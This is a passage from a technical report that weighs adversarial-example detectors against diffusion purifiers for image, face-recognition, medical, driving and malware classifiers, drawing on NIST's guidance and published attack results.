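Even when the average time is short, each flagged image would still take more than 10 seconds, so a detector does not make a slow purifier suitable for a system that must always answer quickly. Attackers could also use the delay to learn which images the detector flagged and search for one it misses. NIST reports that recent black-box attacks usually need fewer than 1,000 queries, but those attacks target classifiers, so evading a detector might take more or fewer.

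An attacker could also waste computing time by sending images that are certain to be flagged, since each would take about 190 times as long to process as an unflagged one. A system that purifies every image is slower for ordinary users, but attackers cannot slow it down this way because it has no faster path for unflagged images.

### What NIST recommends

There is no official rule on when to use a detector. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks, NIST deliberately leaves open how organisations should decide whether to use an AI system, given the attacks and the limits of the defences. It expects them to trade off accuracy against robustness according to which matters more for each use.

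NIST names three classes of defence that have proven resilient: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, which proves mathematically how a network will behave. Detectors are not among them, and NIST cites Carlini and Wagner's attacks on ten detectors and Tramèr's theorem as evidence that detection is hard. It still sees value in knowing that someone is attacking a model, because the operator can respond before the attack does harm. An operator could therefore run a detector only as an alarm, without letting it decide what to purify.

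Purification has somewhat better support. NIST notes that researchers have combined a ready-made diffusion model with an ordinary classifier to get certified protection against L2 perturbations. This method is a form of randomised smoothing, so a detector that exempts some inputs from the noise, as ADP's does, would undermine the guarantee.

NIST recommends measuring accuracy and robustness together and plotting each defence on both. A defence is a poor choice if another does better on one measure and no worse on the other, so an operator can rule out ADP's noise levels above 0.25, which had lower clean accuracy and robust accuracy against BPDA. ADP with its detector is harder to place, because a fair plot would need an attack that tried to evade the detector.

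In a January 2026 discussion draft, NIST (2026) outlined security controls for organisations that use predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast. NIST planned to finish the guidance series in 2027. The draft's two examples are predicting equipment failures and screening job applicants, and its provisional list of controls does not explicitly include purifiers or adversarial-example detectors.

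Several of the proposed controls would still affect the choice. One restricts inputs to trusted sources and approved formats. For images, an operator could require a single format and compression level, which would probably reduce false alarms. Others cover system monitoring, protection against denial of service, and fail-safe procedures, which would include what the system does with a flagged input.

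### Face access

The published tests used fixed collections of images or apps, so the recommendations for all five uses are inferences, except where they describe recorded incidents.

NIST reports that the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its face checks in the second half of 2020, when people were trying to claim unemployment benefits fraudulently. They wore masks, made deepfakes, or presented pictures and videos of other people. In a later case, prosecutors said a man used wigs to get fake driving licences verified as part of a $2.5 million fraud. A detector trained to find small pixel changes would probably miss many of these attempts, because a photograph of another person may contain no perturbation. The operator also needs a check that a live person is in front of the camera.

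For digital perturbations, refusing flagged faces makes more sense than purifying them, because a legitimate user can try again or ask for help, while admitting an impostor may do serious harm. At FaceGuard's false alarm rate, a million legitimate logins would produce about 3,100 refusals. The system should probably also purify unflagged faces, if it can do so quickly and with few false rejections, so that an attack has to get past both the detector and the purifier. Purifying only flagged faces is risky for a login, because any attack the detector misses reaches the recognition system unpurified.

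A watch list is different, because the attacker wants the system to find no match. Refusing to process the face would give the attacker that result, so the system should send flagged faces to an examiner.

### Medical imaging

The examples of health care attacks in NIST's taxonomy involve corrupted training data and stolen information, not altered scans. If images go straight from a hospital's scanner to its own classifier, attacks are probably very rare. With one attack per million scans and a false alarm rate of 1%, staff would see about 10,000 false alarms for each attack. Checking that nobody has changed the file since it left the scanner would be more useful than looking for perturbations.

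Purifying every scan is hard to justify in these conditions because the purifier might remove a faint sign of disease, much as DiffPure removed the main object from an ordinary photograph. The argument for a detector is stronger where outsiders submit scans and stand to gain from the result, as in an insurance claim. There, the system should show clinicians the original image along with the warning, because they cannot tell from a purified scan alone what the purifier removed.

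### Driving

Attacks on road signs work outside the laboratory. NIST describes one in which researchers used black and white stickers to make a sign classifier fail. Such attacks have to work from different distances and angles and in different light, so they often use bold patterns. A purifier designed for faint pixel changes may not remove these patterns.

A car cannot safely refuse to interpret a sign, and it has little time to decide. At 30 frames per second, a false alarm rate of 1% would flag about 1,080 benign frames an hour. These would probably cluster, since neighbouring frames look alike, but the car would still have far too many alarms to brake at each one. A better response to an alarm is to compare the camera's reading with a map or another sensor. This check also needs testing, because NIST warns that combining several kinds of input does not by itself make a model more robust.

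In driving, the purifier has to be fast enough to run on every frame, even with a detector, because an attack may last many frames in a row. Adversarial training may suit driving better than purification, since it adds no delay once the car is on the road.

### Malware scanning

People who write malware have reason to test it against scanners, so an operator should assume that some attackers will learn about the defence. NIST lists several successful attacks on commercial products, including one that worked generally against Cylance's malware detector. Researchers also trained a substitute model to defeat another company's email protection. These were demonstrations, and NIST knows of no real attacks that resulted from them.

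Purifying every file loses relatively few correct labels here, since MalPurifier wrongly flagged only about 2 more benign apps in every 100. Suppose that attacks always beat the bare classifier, that a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and that f and m are again 5% and 10%. Purify-all would then be better if altered malware made up more than about 2% of files. A site where strangers upload suspicious files might exceed that share, while a company scanning its own software probably would not. If attackers could always evade the detector, the threshold would fall to about 0.2%. But MalPurifier could turn out to repair less malware under stronger attacks than reported, which would weaken the case for purification.

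A scanner can also quarantine a flagged file until an analyst reviews it, since most installations can be delayed longer than a car's decisions can. A detector is more useful when the scanner doesn't have to decide immediately. The operator should not automatically allow unflagged files, because every attack that PAD-SMA's detector missed also fooled its classifier.

### Photo tagging

A wrong tag on a holiday photograph does little harm, and few people have a reason to cause one. Based on the figures in the million-input example, an operator should use no defense unless a successful attack is at least 15 times as bad as an ordinary mistake. If the operator still wants a purifier, putting a detector in front of it would save most of the computing time and leave most benign photographs unpurified. Even with a false alarm rate of 27%, the detector would recover about 7 of the 9.66 points of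 accuracy that ADP's purifier loses.

The case for a detector is stronger if the same tags decide which pictures a site removes, because people who post banned material have a strong reason to attack and a missed picture does more harm. But refusing every flagged photograph would penalise people whose phones or apps compress heavily. Purifying flagged photographs or sending them to human review would be fairer, with the threshold set on the site's own traffic. A small trial would not be enough, because Kim and colleagues' cropping detector had an AUROC of 0.952 in a controlled test with 400 compressed photographs, yet raised many false alarms on the competition's images.
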